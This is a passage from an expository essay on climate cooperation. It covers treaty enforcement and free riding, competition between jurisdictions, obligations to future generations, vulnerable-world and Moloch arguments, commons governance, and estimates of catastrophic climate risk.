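Like the fish farmers, governments face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose all ten countries promise to cut 100 tonnes every year, and to return to cutting 10 tonnes permanently if any of them cheats. A country that cheats gains $4,050 in the first year and loses $4,050 in every later one. Cheating pays only if the country values a dollar next year at less than 50 cents today, which few governments do. Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, known as folk theorems, for any number of players who are patient enough.

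Treaties enforced by threats have the same weakness as the farmers' threat on the lake. After one farmer cheats, carrying out the threat would leave the other nine with $950 a year each, while forgiving the cheat would return them to $5,000. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore requires that the countries punishing a cheat not prefer, as a group, to let it off. The more members a treaty has, the more they sacrifice by punishing, and this limits its size even if governments are extremely patient. Depending on the problem, the limit can be fewer than three countries or at least 200. But Barrett finds that when a treaty among 200 countries does hold, the total gain from it is small.

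Some scholars of international law reply that states mostly keep their promises without being threatened. Barrett accepts this for the sake of argument but finds that it hardly helps, because no rule of international law obliges countries to sign a treaty in the first place. A punishment severe enough to keep a country from leaving a treaty would also make it comply, so free riding by countries outside the treaty is a harder problem than noncompliance by those inside it.

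Members could instead pay outsiders to join. In the ten-country example, a fourth member's entry is worth $250 to each of the first three and costs the newcomer $150, so the three could each pay it $50 and still come out ahead. But each of them would then net $1,350, when it could get $1,550 by leaving. Payments enlarge the treaty only if the countries that pay have some other reason to stay.

The payments are themselves a shared good, since each donor would like the others to provide them. Barrett's FAO report models rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve species. In one version with 20 donors and expensive conservation, donors acting separately save a third of the available diversity. Acting together, they would save nine-tenths, but no more than three donors can sustain full cooperation. When conservation costs a hundredth as much, up to 23 donors can cooperate fully, but cooperation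 adds little because donors acting separately already save 98%.

Penalties in another area, such as trade, can change the calculation more. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost every outsider a little over $350. A country outside a nine-member treaty would lose more than $3,150 in trade, which is more than it saves by staying out. The same penalty per member is also large enough at every smaller treaty size, so the treaty would grow to include all ten countries. This is the idea behind a climate club, a group of states that share a carbon price and penalise outsiders' trade.

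The restrictions usually hurt members' own consumers and exporters too, so members may be reluctant to impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members, but the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no comparable way to deter free riders.

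### Competition for factories when the smoke stays at home

Much pollution, unlike carbon dioxide, stays near its source. The worry with local pollution is a race to the bottom rather than free riding, but *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) showed that such a race need not happen.

In their model, many towns compete for capital, such as factories and machines. Each town is too small to affect the return that capital earns elsewhere. Each town's residents are workers with the same interests, and its officials do what the majority wants. Pollution stays inside the town, and doubling all the inputs to production doubles the output. The officials choose a tax on capital and a standard for environmental quality, knowing that more capital will raise wages.

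Suppose a stricter smoke standard in a town would make production there $1 million a year more expensive. The owners of capital will not accept a lower return than they could get elsewhere, so some of them move their money out until wages have fallen by $1 million. The residents therefore pay the whole cost of the standard and get the whole benefit. They vote for the standard if they value the cleaner air at $1.2 million, and against it if they value the air at $800,000. In both cases, a national government that cared about everybody equally would make the same choice. For a similar reason, towns set no tax on capital beyond the cost of the services it uses, such as police and fire protection.

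The result fails if the town has to tax capital to pay for other things. Suppose the capital that leaves would have paid $300,000 a year in tax. The stricter standard now costs the town $1.3 million, so the residents reject it even though they value the cleaner air at $1.2 million. The country would have lost only $1 million, because the capital would pay tax wherever it went. Each town therefore sets its standard too low to keep revenue that another town would otherwise collect. If towns subsidise capital instead, they set their standards too strictly.

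### The dispute over the race to the bottom

American environmental law rests partly on the fear that states will undercut one another. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) describes the usual argument. Two identical states both set their environmental standards at seven on a ten-point scale. One lowers its standard to attract factories, and the other follows to win them back. Both end at four, with as many factories as before and dirtier air. Federal minimum standards would prevent this.

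Richard Revesz, a law professor who had once taught this argument, attacked it in 1992. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997) restates the attack and answers his critics. He argues that states competing for factories are selling the right to locate there, and that competition between sellers is normally good. He relies on Oates and Schwab for the formal case. He accepts that strategic behaviour can undermine their result, but says it may make standards either too lax or too strict, depending on whether the firm or the state has market power. He adds that under a federal minimum for clean air, states may instead compete by relaxing other regulations or by cutting taxes and public services.

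Daniel Esty, another law professor, replied that states do behave strategically, and that industry lobbying and pollution across state lines are everywhere. He also thought environmental policy was especially unsuited to competition because its effects are technically obscure and sometimes irreversible. Revesz answered that lobbying and cross-border pollution are separate problems with their own remedies, and that neither shows competition lowers standards. In *Toward Optimal Environmental Governance* (1999), Esty shifts the argument to how governments regulate, which he thinks matters more than which level of government does it. He wants state and federal bodies to check and challenge one another, and considers competition among states alone "too thin" a model.

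Swire accepts that competition usually makes rules laxer and asks whether this is desirable. In the models, officials know how many factories a weaker standard will attract, how far wages will rise, how much damage the pollution will do and how residents weigh these effects. Real officials know none of this exactly, and Swire argues that their mistakes will mostly favour industry. The costs of a rule come early, in dollars, and fall on a few firms that know they will pay, while the benefits come later and are spread over many people, who may never learn that the rule spared them an illness. A firm also knows better than the state how much a bargain is worth to the firm. Officials who merely believe that they are in a race with other states, or find it convenient to say so, may weaken their standards unnecessarily.

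The bias can reverse. A proposed waste dump would visibly harm a few neighbours, who organise against it and often win even where the region needs the dump. Swire's account therefore predicts rules that are too lax for diffuse harms and too strict for concentrated ones, which fits experience better than a race in only one direction.

Kirsten Engel, another critic, surveyed state environmental regulators, and nearly a third said their state had changed a standard in response to a laxer one elsewhere. Other studies found that environmental rules have little effect on where firms locate, so Engel concluded that states were giving up clean air for almost no benefit. Revesz objected that the original standards might have been too strict, and the survey can't show whether they were.

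Revesz is right that competition does not by itself make standards too lax, and Swire concedes that lobbyists may be as strong in Washington as in the state capitals. But Revesz's defence of competition applies only to pollution that stays within one state. He calls pollution across state lines a compelling reason for federal action, and says the Clean Air Act of 1970 handled it badly. The act set standards for local air quality, which states could meet by letting factories build taller chimneys that sent the smoke to their neighbours. The number of chimneys over 500 feet high in the United States rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

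Carbon dioxide crosses every border, so the defence does not apply to it. Competition for factories can even lower the $10 price that each of the ten countries would set alone. If carbon leakage cancels 40% of a country's cuts, each tonne it cuts prevents only $6 of damage to that country, so its best price falls to $6.

### A treaty cannot include the unborn

Trade penalties and payments work only between governments that exist at the same time, but many of the people whom carbon dioxide will harm are not yet born. Maggi and Staiger (2022) study this problem in *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta*. They set aside free riding and enforcement and examine what even a perfectly obeyed treaty could achieve.

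In the main model of Maggi and Staiger's 2020 draft, each generation cares only about its own consumption and its own climate. Its emissions harm living people in other countries, later generations at home and later generations abroad. A treaty can address only the first of these harms. Suppose that in the ten-country example each tonne also did $10 of damage to the next generation in every country. The right price would then be $200, but the best treaty among the living would still set it at $100. The draft suggests that this limit may be more severe than free riding, because trade threats can at least influence current governments, while nothing similar protects later generations.

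The model also has a brink, an amount of carbon in the air beyond which life becomes nearly unlivable. If all countries share the same brink, they emit freely until they reach it and then stop, even without a treaty. Suppose the ten countries must cut 1,000 tonnes this year to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each of them $20,000. If the other nine cut 100 tonnes each, the tenth nets $5,000 by doing the same and loses $10,950 by cutting only 10, so it no longer has any reason to free ride.

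A country that expects the others to fail might still give up, since its own 100 tonnes would then achieve nothing. A treaty may therefore help countries coordinate at the brink, but it needs no penalties. Maggi and Staiger suggest that this might explain why governments moved from the binding targets of the Kyoto Protocol to the voluntary pledges of the Paris Agreement. That explanation seems too charitable to governments, since most carbon dioxide emissions still carry no price and governments are not acting as if catastrophe were a year away.

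The last-minute rescue leaves the generation at the brink and all later ones with a bad climate, and they must also keep their emissions low enough to stop it from getting worse. A treaty among earlier generations would slow the approach to the brink, but less than a planner who gave weight to later generations would. For some positions of the brink, the treaty only delays the world's arrival there, while the planner would keep the world away permanently.

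Avoiding catastrophe also depends on every country knowing where the threshold is. Maggi and Staiger cite a 2013 paper in which Barrett shows that countries may cross a threshold when its position is uncertain. Researchers have since tested this prediction in laboratories. Under such uncertainty, countries free ride again, and enforcement is needed again.

The outlook is worse for vulnerable countries if each country has its own brink. A low-lying state such as the Maldives may face ruin while larger emitters remain fairly comfortable. Without a treaty, the others consider only the cost of taking in its refugees, and under mild conditions in the model some countries collapse. A treaty may save some, though usually fewer than a planner would. In a few cases the planner would let a country collapse that would survive under the treaty, because saving it would restrict every later generation's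 emissions. In the 2020 draft, each collapse also makes the next one less likely, since fewer countries remain to emit and each would have to take in more refugees.

Maggi and Staiger find that their main conclusions still hold when they add parents' concern for their children to the model. This concern also creates a new kind of free riding. A country that expects the world to reach a shared brink in the next generation has less reason to cut its own emissions now, because all countries will share the burden of stopping at the brink. When countries have different brinks, resilient ones can likewise leave the cuts to vulnerable ones, which will have to reduce their emissions later to save themselves.

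## Arguments about the long run: selection, vulnerable worlds and world government

Even if today's governments agreed on a carbon price and punished any country that dropped it, later governments would have to keep it for generations while rivals could gain by cheating. Several writers on the long-run future argue that competition will eventually break this restraint unless a world government, or something nearly as strong, holds the competition back.

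### Small gains that add up to disaster

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for useful inventions, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom's hypothesis is roughly that the urn contains at least one.

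"By default" means while the world stays in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone wants forbidden, and no mechanism reliably solves problems that need global cooperation. People and states also have a wide mix of motives. Many act in their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

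He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by 15% or less.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into types. The one closest to pollution is the Type-2b vulnerability, which he illustrates with a scenario called "worse global warming". The argument runs as follows:

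1. Some technology lets a great many people gain a little from an act that does a little harm.
2. If enough of them do it, the combined harm devastates civilisation.
3. In the semi-anarchic condition, nothing reliably stops enough of them.
4. So if the technology arrives while the world is still in that condition, devastation is extremely likely.

Carbon dioxide plainly fits the first premise, but it is much less clear that it fits the second. Bostrom has to change several facts to make it fit. He takes 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 as a typical forecast if nobody acts, but in his scenario the climate is several times more sensitive and the world warms by 15 or 20°C. Fossil fuels might also be cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy more expensive. The gas might build up for years without much visible harm before temperatures rose sharply. He may also have to assume that geoengineering,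 the deliberate cooling of the planet, is impossible.

Even the first of these changes is hard to reconcile with the Earth's history. The air held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, roughly ten times today's level, and Bostrom notes that complex life would probably not have evolved if the climate had been so sensitive. He suggests a less remote possibility, that industry might have found far larger uses for CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. CFCs also trap heat very strongly, so the effect on the climate could have been dramatic, though delayed.

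To test the third premise, he imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. Making people twice as altruistic would raise the saving needed to tempt them from, say, 1% to 2%, which would help only if the actual saving were between the two.

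But if people will do harm for 1% of their income, a charge of slightly more than 1% will stop them. A price suits this kind of danger well. Emissions take time to build up, and Bostrom accepts that governments can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. He therefore does not think this problem needs the constant, universal surveillance he considers for other dangers.

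A price would be useless against a catastrophe that a single act could cause. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. A tax on sparks would fail if it deterred all but one experimenter, and nobody would think to impose the tax until someone understood the chemistry. Nielsen still sees a place for Pigouvian taxes on dangerous technologies, including a possible "AI danger tax", and compares this to a carbon tax because some of the harm lies in the future.

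The harder problem is coordination between governments. A state that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly might still decline to adopt one, which is why Bostrom looks to global governance that could compel every state to do its part. But his own example is a little less hopeless than it looks. If devastation requires half of humanity to take part, countries containing just over half of humanity can prevent it by abstaining, whatever the others do. A country would gladly give up 1% of its income if its restraint made the difference. Each would prefer that others make the sacrifice, but they all lose if they can't agree on who will.

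Fear of a shared disaster does not always produce an agreement, though. Both superpowers faced the threat of nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons. He also mentions the ozone treaty as an agreement that worked.

Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger government. Actual global warming is weak evidence for choosing between the two, because Bostrom had to imagine it several times worse to use it as an example of a vulnerable world.

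### Three ways to stop competition

Competition could also lead to an outcome nobody wanted, even without a disaster. Assadi raises this concern in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, where the main historical example of an evolutionary future is the rise of farming. A hectare of crops feeds more people than a hectare of hunting ground, so farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers and drove them off the land, although the early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. Most people would probably not have chosen this change, but nobody was in a position to decide whether it happened.

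Assadi imagines the same thing happening again with digital minds that evolve to be better workers, or with space settlers who care only about spreading. Large externalities are another possible form. Only three conditions could prevent such a future:

- a world government that bans practices which give an advantage but which people do not want
- multilateral coordination strong enough to do the same without a central power
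- a defensive advantage so strong that a society can ignore its rivals, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could before ships reached them

None of these guarantees a chosen future, because a world government might do nothing or fall apart. Assadi argues that without any of them, an evolutionary future is unavoidable. Writing G for world government, C for strong coordination and D for defensive advantage, this gives a lower bound on its probability:

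P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that no world government will form, a 70% chance that states will then fail to coordinate, and a 75% chance that defence will then have no great advantage. Multiplying these gives 42%. If there is also a 10% chance that humanity dies out first, the figure falls to about 38%.

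These numbers are invented, and Assadi does not offer any. The formula is meant to show that a person must be fairly confident, but not extremely so, to dismiss the danger. Someone who gave each condition a 63% chance, assuming the earlier ones had failed, would get a lower bound of about 5%. At 78% each, it would be about 1%.

But the failures are probably correlated. If distrust keeps states from ever forming a world government, it will also make it harder for them to coordinate. The second probability should therefore be higher than a person's general view of diplomacy would suggest.

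The formula also assumes that unrestrained competition always wins in the end. If it had only an even chance of winning, the 42% would fall to 21%. How strongly selection acts on societies therefore matters as much as any of the three conditions.

The third condition does not help with carbon pricing. A state that nobody can invade may feel free to tax its own emissions, but its defences do not protect it from its neighbours' emissions. Only a world government or strong coordination can limit everyone's emissions. On the invented figures above, there is a 56% chance of having neither. Collapse might still be avoided in that case, because clean energy may become so cheap that nobody needs to restrain their emissions.

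In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi points out that under a world government, global warming would be an issue for ordinary domestic regulation, which almost every country manages with some success. A world government would turn free riding between states into the problem that Pigou's tax solves.

### Multipolar traps as a common cause

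Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" takes its title from a god to whom the people of Carthage are said to have sacrificed children in return for victory. Besides the fish-farm lake, its examples of multipolar traps include arms races, sweatshops and the spread of farming.

His argument begins with parties competing for one thing, such as profit or military power. Sooner or later somebody finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else that people value. Those who make the sacrifice do well, and the others copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before but worse off, and the process repeats when the next such opportunity appears.

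Alexander thinks four things have kept this in check: physical limits (a slave owner who works his slaves to death loses their labour), spare resources, the need for companies and politicians to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate through such things as governments and customs. He argues that technology will weaken all four. If he is right, competition will eventually strip away everything people value, unless a single power controls all of it. A well-run country cannot save itself by shutting its borders, because foreign armies, diseases and economic rivals can still destroy it. Alexander hopes a benevolent superintelligent AI will be the single power.

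Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on global risks, makes a similar case in talks and interviews. He argues that win-lose competition, amplified by technology whose power grows exponentially, eventually destroys the civilisation it takes place in. He sees climate change, species loss and new weapons as symptoms of this one process, so he thinks treating them separately will not be enough. He also fears that a power strong enough to stop the competition would become a tyranny.

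This is a largely accurate description of environmental damage. Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist, writes in Sustainability by Numbers' *The Moloch Trap of Environmental Problems* that she struggled to think of an environmental problem that did not fit the pattern. People overfish, clear forests and pump out groundwater partly because someone else will if they don't. She calls these games zero-sum, which is not quite right. In a zero-sum game one player's loss is another's gain, whereas in a multipolar trap all the players can lose at once, so they can also all gain by getting out.

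It is too broad as an account of catastrophe in general. Bostrom's other types include disasters that would happen by bad luck even if everyone cooperated, and disasters caused by a few people who want destruction. A single authority can also ruin an environment without pressure from a local rival. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and most of the sea dried up. A world government could make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale.

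Technology can weaken restraint, but it can also help strangers trust each other. Assadi gives the example of someone buying from a seller in Indonesia on eBay. The buyer has little hope that the Indonesian police will step in if the seller cheats, but the seller wants to keep a good rating. Assadi also considers reliable lie detectors, AI assistants for negotiators, and cryptography that could prove a fact about a weapon without revealing its design. Better technology could also make deception more effective, so it is hard to know which effect will be larger. Alexander's argument requires the harmful effect to be larger almost everywhere, and he doesn't show that it will be.

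### People who escape the trap

In the reply on Nintil, "Slaying Alexander's Moloch", José Luis Ricón gives reasons for optimism besides repeated dealings. One is that people care about each other a little. Ricón suggests that assuming people are 95% selfish, rather than completely selfish, would be enough.

Giving others' losses 5% of the weight of one's own does little to curb pollution. In the example with ten countries, each tonne of carbon dioxide does $10 of damage at home and $90 abroad. A country that gave foreigners' losses this weight would raise its carbon price from $10 to $14.50, when the right price is $100. On the fish farms' lake, a filter would be worth running only if a farmer valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. A small amount of goodwill helps most when restraint costs little or when others will reciprocate.

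Ricón's second point is that human societies do not evolve blindly. Evolution can do nothing about an approaching meteorite, but people can see it coming and act. They can also learn from other people's successes without waiting for the failures to die out. This is a good reply to those who compare markets too closely with natural selection. It is a weaker reply to the trap itself, because Alexander argues that people can see where they are heading and still have no reason to turn back alone.

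The most practical part of Nintil's reply is a contract in which every fish farmer promises to run a filter. It takes effect only if all of them sign, and a court then enforces it. Each farmer chooses between $700 a month with the contract and nothing without it, so no farmer benefits from refusing to sign and hoping that the others will clean the water.

This works as long as people believe that a single refusal will void the contract. If Mike refuses, the other 999 farmers would still be better off signing a new one without him, and Mike knows it. Likewise, nine of the ten countries gain by going ahead without the tenth. Ricón's farmers can at least go to a judge, who may rule that Mike had no right to pollute the lake, but a state can ignore such a ruling.

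### Fishing spots in Alanya

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) that people would ruin a shared resource unless the state either ran it or divided it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people shared a resource without either arrangement. Assadi retells one of them, about the fishing community of Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey.

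In the 1970s the fishers there agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the fishing ground into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats did not interfere with each other, and drew lots for starting spots. Each day every boat moved along by one spot, so over the season everyone fished both the good spots and the bad ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

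The rotation made cheating easy to notice. A fisher who found another boat in his spot knew at once who had broken the rule, and he stood to lose a day's catch if he ignored it, so he had a reason to defend the rule even if he didn't care about the fishery as a whole. A fish farmer on the lake, by contrast, would hardly notice if one other farmer cheated.

Keeping outsiders away also matters. A reader's comment under the essay on Nintil describes another self-governed fishery, Port Lameron Harbour, where local crews claim eleven miles of coast and defend it, so the fishery needed some force even though it may not have needed a ruler.

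These conditions are missing for carbon dioxide. No single victim of a tonne emitted in Texas has much reason to confront the emitter, as a fisher whose spot is taken does, and nobody can shut the emitter out. Ostrom's cases disprove the claim that only a state or private ownership can prevent the overuse of a shared resource. They also show that shared management can last, since farmers in Switzerland and Japan have kept common land from overuse for centuries. But they give little reason to expect that states will manage the atmosphere the way Alanya's fishers managed their fishery.

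### Making restraint pay

Ritchie's answer is to change what people gain from restraint. She writes that countries burn fossil fuels because they want the energy. If a cleaner source supplies it more cheaply, a country can switch purely out of self-interest. China builds clean energy at home and sells solar panels and batteries abroad because it is profitable.

Sustainability by Numbers gives similar examples from other fields. The world's catch of wild fish has barely risen in the past decade, although people eat more seafood, because fish farms have supplied the difference. In Kenya, wildlife tourism earns money for local communities, so a poacher who kills an elephant takes income from his neighbours. They have a reason to report him, much as a fisher in Alanya has a reason to report someone who takes his spot.

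A cheap substitute addresses the problem Alexander and Assadi raise more directly than any treaty. If clean power costs less than coal, a state that uses it grows richer than a rival that burns coal, and competition spreads the cleaner practice without enforcement.

But cheap substitutes do not exist for everything. A country that insists on cement made with almost no emissions, for example, still bears an extra cost. Substitutes can also have side effects. Ritchie accepts that higher crop yields sometimes encourage farmers to clear more forest, because each new field earns more. And as some buyers give up coal, its price may fall for the rest. She therefore treats substitutes, laws, coordination and social disapproval as parts of one solution. Governments could not realistically have banned new petrol cars before good electric ones existed, and strict catch limits were as important as fish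 farming to the recovery of wild fish. A carbon price supports this approach by making existing substitutes profitable and giving inventors a market for new ones.

### How fast does restraint lose?

Some practices last a long time even though they cost a good deal and no substitute makes up for them. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Dropping the restrictions would probably make those countries richer and healthier, yet rivals have not overrun them. (The example also shows that a costly practice can survive without being a good one. These rules have probably increased carbon dioxide emissions.)

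An example shows why such practices can last. Suppose two states have equal output today, and one adopts a carbon price while its rival does not and grows by 2% a year. Both benefit from a cooler climate, so only the cost of the carbon price affects their relative size.

| Cost of restraint | Output after 100 years, compared with the rival | Years until half the rival's size | Years until a twentieth |
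|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 1% | 99% | Never | Never |
| Growth slower by 0.1 points a year | 91% | 700 | 3,050 |
| Growth slower by 0.5 points a year | 61% | 140 | 610 |
| Growth slower by 1 point a year | 37% | 70 | 300 |

How far a country falls behind depends on whether restraint lowers its output once or slows its growth. A state that spends 1% of its output on cleaner production every year stays about 1% behind. In the standard textbook model of growth, the slightly poorer state also invests slightly less, so the loss rises to about 1.5% and then levels off. The state would belong in the lower rows only if the carbon price kept slowing the discovery of better ways to produce things. A carbon price could also speed up some discoveries.

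Carbon pricing has cost little so far. Governments' revenue from it in 2025 was roughly 0.1% of world output, and most of that was a transfer rather than a loss. A price equal to the full damage from emissions would cost more.

Even in the second row, the restraint would not have to continue for 700 years. A carbon price is a burden only while dirty methods are cheaper than clean ones. If clean methods take another century to become as cheap, the careful state will end up 9% smaller than its rival, and the two will then grow at the same rate.

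Recent history suggests that 9% is not enough for the rival to push it aside. North Korea's output is about a twentieth of South Korea's, and it survives because it has nuclear weapons and a lot of artillery aimed at Seoul. Assadi thinks that a coalition with 5% of the world's output might withstand one with the other 95% if it had nuclear weapons. A growth gap of 0.1 percentage points would take about three thousand years to make one state twenty times the size of another.

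A growth gap did matter in the Industrial Revolution. By Assadi's figures, it took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and from the margins of world politics to the front rank. Britain's output therefore grew seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world's. If this took two centuries, Britain must have grown faster than the rest of the world by about 1.4 percentage points a year, fourteen times the gap in the second row. A country that banned coal in 1800 might well have missed this growth and lost its independence as a result, whereas a country that gives up coal today has other sources of power.

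The lead in wealth that one state needs to displace another depends on the weapons of the time. If someone found a reliable way to stop nuclear missiles, a much smaller lead might be enough for conquest.

Output also probably doesn't determine which states survive. A firm whose costs are slightly above its rivals' loses customers and may go bankrupt, but a country with higher costs becomes somewhat poorer, its wages or currency fall, and it continues to export the goods in which it has a comparative advantage. States disappear through conquest, union or break-up, and wealth is only one influence on these. Selection may work through births instead. In the interview on Hear This Idea, Assadi mentions the argument that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually make up much of the population, and recommends a paper that disputes it.

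Selection also needs something that lasts long enough to be selected. A carbon tax may not survive the next election, let alone 700 years. A country with the tax and a rival without it may swap policies several times before the difference in growth has any noticeable effect. Assadi similarly argues that technology now changes too fast for any set of institutions to win before conditions change again.

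That protection may be temporary. If invention slows down, selection will have longer to work on whatever is left. Economic growth would slow as well, and if populations kept growing, people might fall back towards bare subsistence and have nothing to spare for costly principles. Even a growth disadvantage of 0.01 percentage points a year would halve a state's relative size in about 7,000 years. This is a reasonable worry about practices that must last for ever, but a weak argument against a carbon price, which may be needed for a century or two.

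Imitation is a more immediate danger than conquest because it works much faster. A government can give up its carbon price merely because it believes its factories are leaving, or fears that its voters believe it. The EU's concessions on free permits took years rather than centuries, and Swire's account of American states suggests that officials may weaken their rules in response to competition that barely exists.

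### The price of a world government

A world government could remove the reason for such fears by charging everyone the same, but it might also be a disaster. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured it, political progress might end, because no other state would be left to show a better way to live. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more secure. Competition between states causes free riding, but it also makes some kinds of bad government harder to sustain.

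A world government might not last, either. Assadi notes that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time that the Earth can still support life. For these reasons, Assadi suspects that better coordination between states is a more promising aim.

Bostrom's own argument requires only an institution that can settle the few problems that would be devastating if left unsolved. It could leave other matters to national governments, so it need not be a full world state. He wants it in place early, because countries can take decades to negotiate a treaty and a new danger may leave much less time. Negotiations over carbon dioxide have been slow even with plenty of warning.

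Under one proposal for strengthening treaties, which Assadi takes from Jon Hovi and colleagues, governments would deposit money in advance and lose it if they broke their promises. In the ten-country example, a country that cheats on a full treaty gains $4,050 in a year. A larger deposit would make cheating unprofitable, even if no one believed threats of later punishment. But countries that never sign pay no deposit, so they could still free ride.

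## Estimates of the danger: how likely collapse is and what price it would justify

How much governments should give up for an agreement depends on what would happen without one. Philosophers and climate researchers have tried to estimate the chance of ruin, and economists have tried to price the damage that each tonne of carbon dioxide does. Both tasks are difficult because nobody has observed the worst outcomes, which could matter more than all the others combined.

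### How hot the world may get

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints part of UNEP's annual assessment, which concludes that warming will pass 1.5°C, the lower limit in the Paris Agreement, whatever governments do now. If deep cuts began immediately, warming would probably peak at 1.7–1.8°C and might return to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions to fall 45% by 2035, whereas countries' current pledges, if all kept, would reduce them by 11–15%.

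UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 2.2–3.4°C. If every government also met its long-term targets, the central estimate would fall to 1.9°C. The tracker's current-policy projection was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024, so it has hardly changed in five years.

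### The odds of ruin

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 1 in 6. That estimate covers every danger, including engineered diseases and AI. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he put the chance from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 and considered other environmental damage about as dangerous.

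These odds are personal judgements rather than the output of a model. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord warned readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective, and intended them to convey only the right order of magnitude. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the climate risk was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. Ord breaks the problem into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause and how much damage the warming will do. He reports important news on the first two, but the damage is still the weakest part of the estimate.

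John Halstead's book-length report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) works through the same steps in much more detail. Halstead estimates that people could recover 1–3 trillion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels, far less than the 5 or 10 trillion that some studies assume. Burning all of it would most likely warm the world by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. But under the policies of 2022, Halstead expected about 2.7°C of warming, with a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C.

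Halstead then looks for ways in which warming could kill everyone. The most plausible is a runaway greenhouse effect, but models suggest that this would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than the recoverable fossil fuels could produce. The Earth has also been as much as 17°C hotter than today without losing all its life. A more worrying possibility is that clouds break up at around 1,200 parts per million and add another 8°C, which might kill hundreds of millions of people. Halstead finds it hard to put the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe, mainly through war between great powers, is about 1 in 100,000, and Halstead finds it hard to put that risk above 1 in 1,000.

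Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) give no odds of collapse in *Climate Endgame*, arguing that nobody can objectively assign probabilities to outcomes this uncertain. They also argue that researchers have neglected warming of 3°C or more because international targets and a culture of caution lead them to study milder cases. They are most concerned about failures that set off other failures. For example, a cyclone might knock out a region's electricity just before a deadly heatwave, or failed harvests in several countries might lead to food riots and war. Climate change could also make it harder to recover from another disaster, such as nuclear war.

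Their evidence includes a projection that about 2 billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. The projection assumes fast population growth and about 2.8°C of warming by then, but current policies would produce that much warming only around 2100. They also cite a study of the four leading maize regions, where the yearly chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. One bad harvest is far less serious than collapse, but several in a row could be much worse than the same losses spread over decades.

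The authors also have different outcomes in mind, so their conclusions conflict less than they first appear to.

| Outcome | What it involves | Estimate for climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential | About 1 in 1,000 in a century |
| Extinction by direct effects (Halstead) | Everyone dies | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
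| Global catastrophe (Kemp and colleagues) | A quarter of humanity dies and systems such as food supply break down | None |
| Global decimation (Kemp and colleagues) | A tenth of humanity dies, with similar breakdowns | None |

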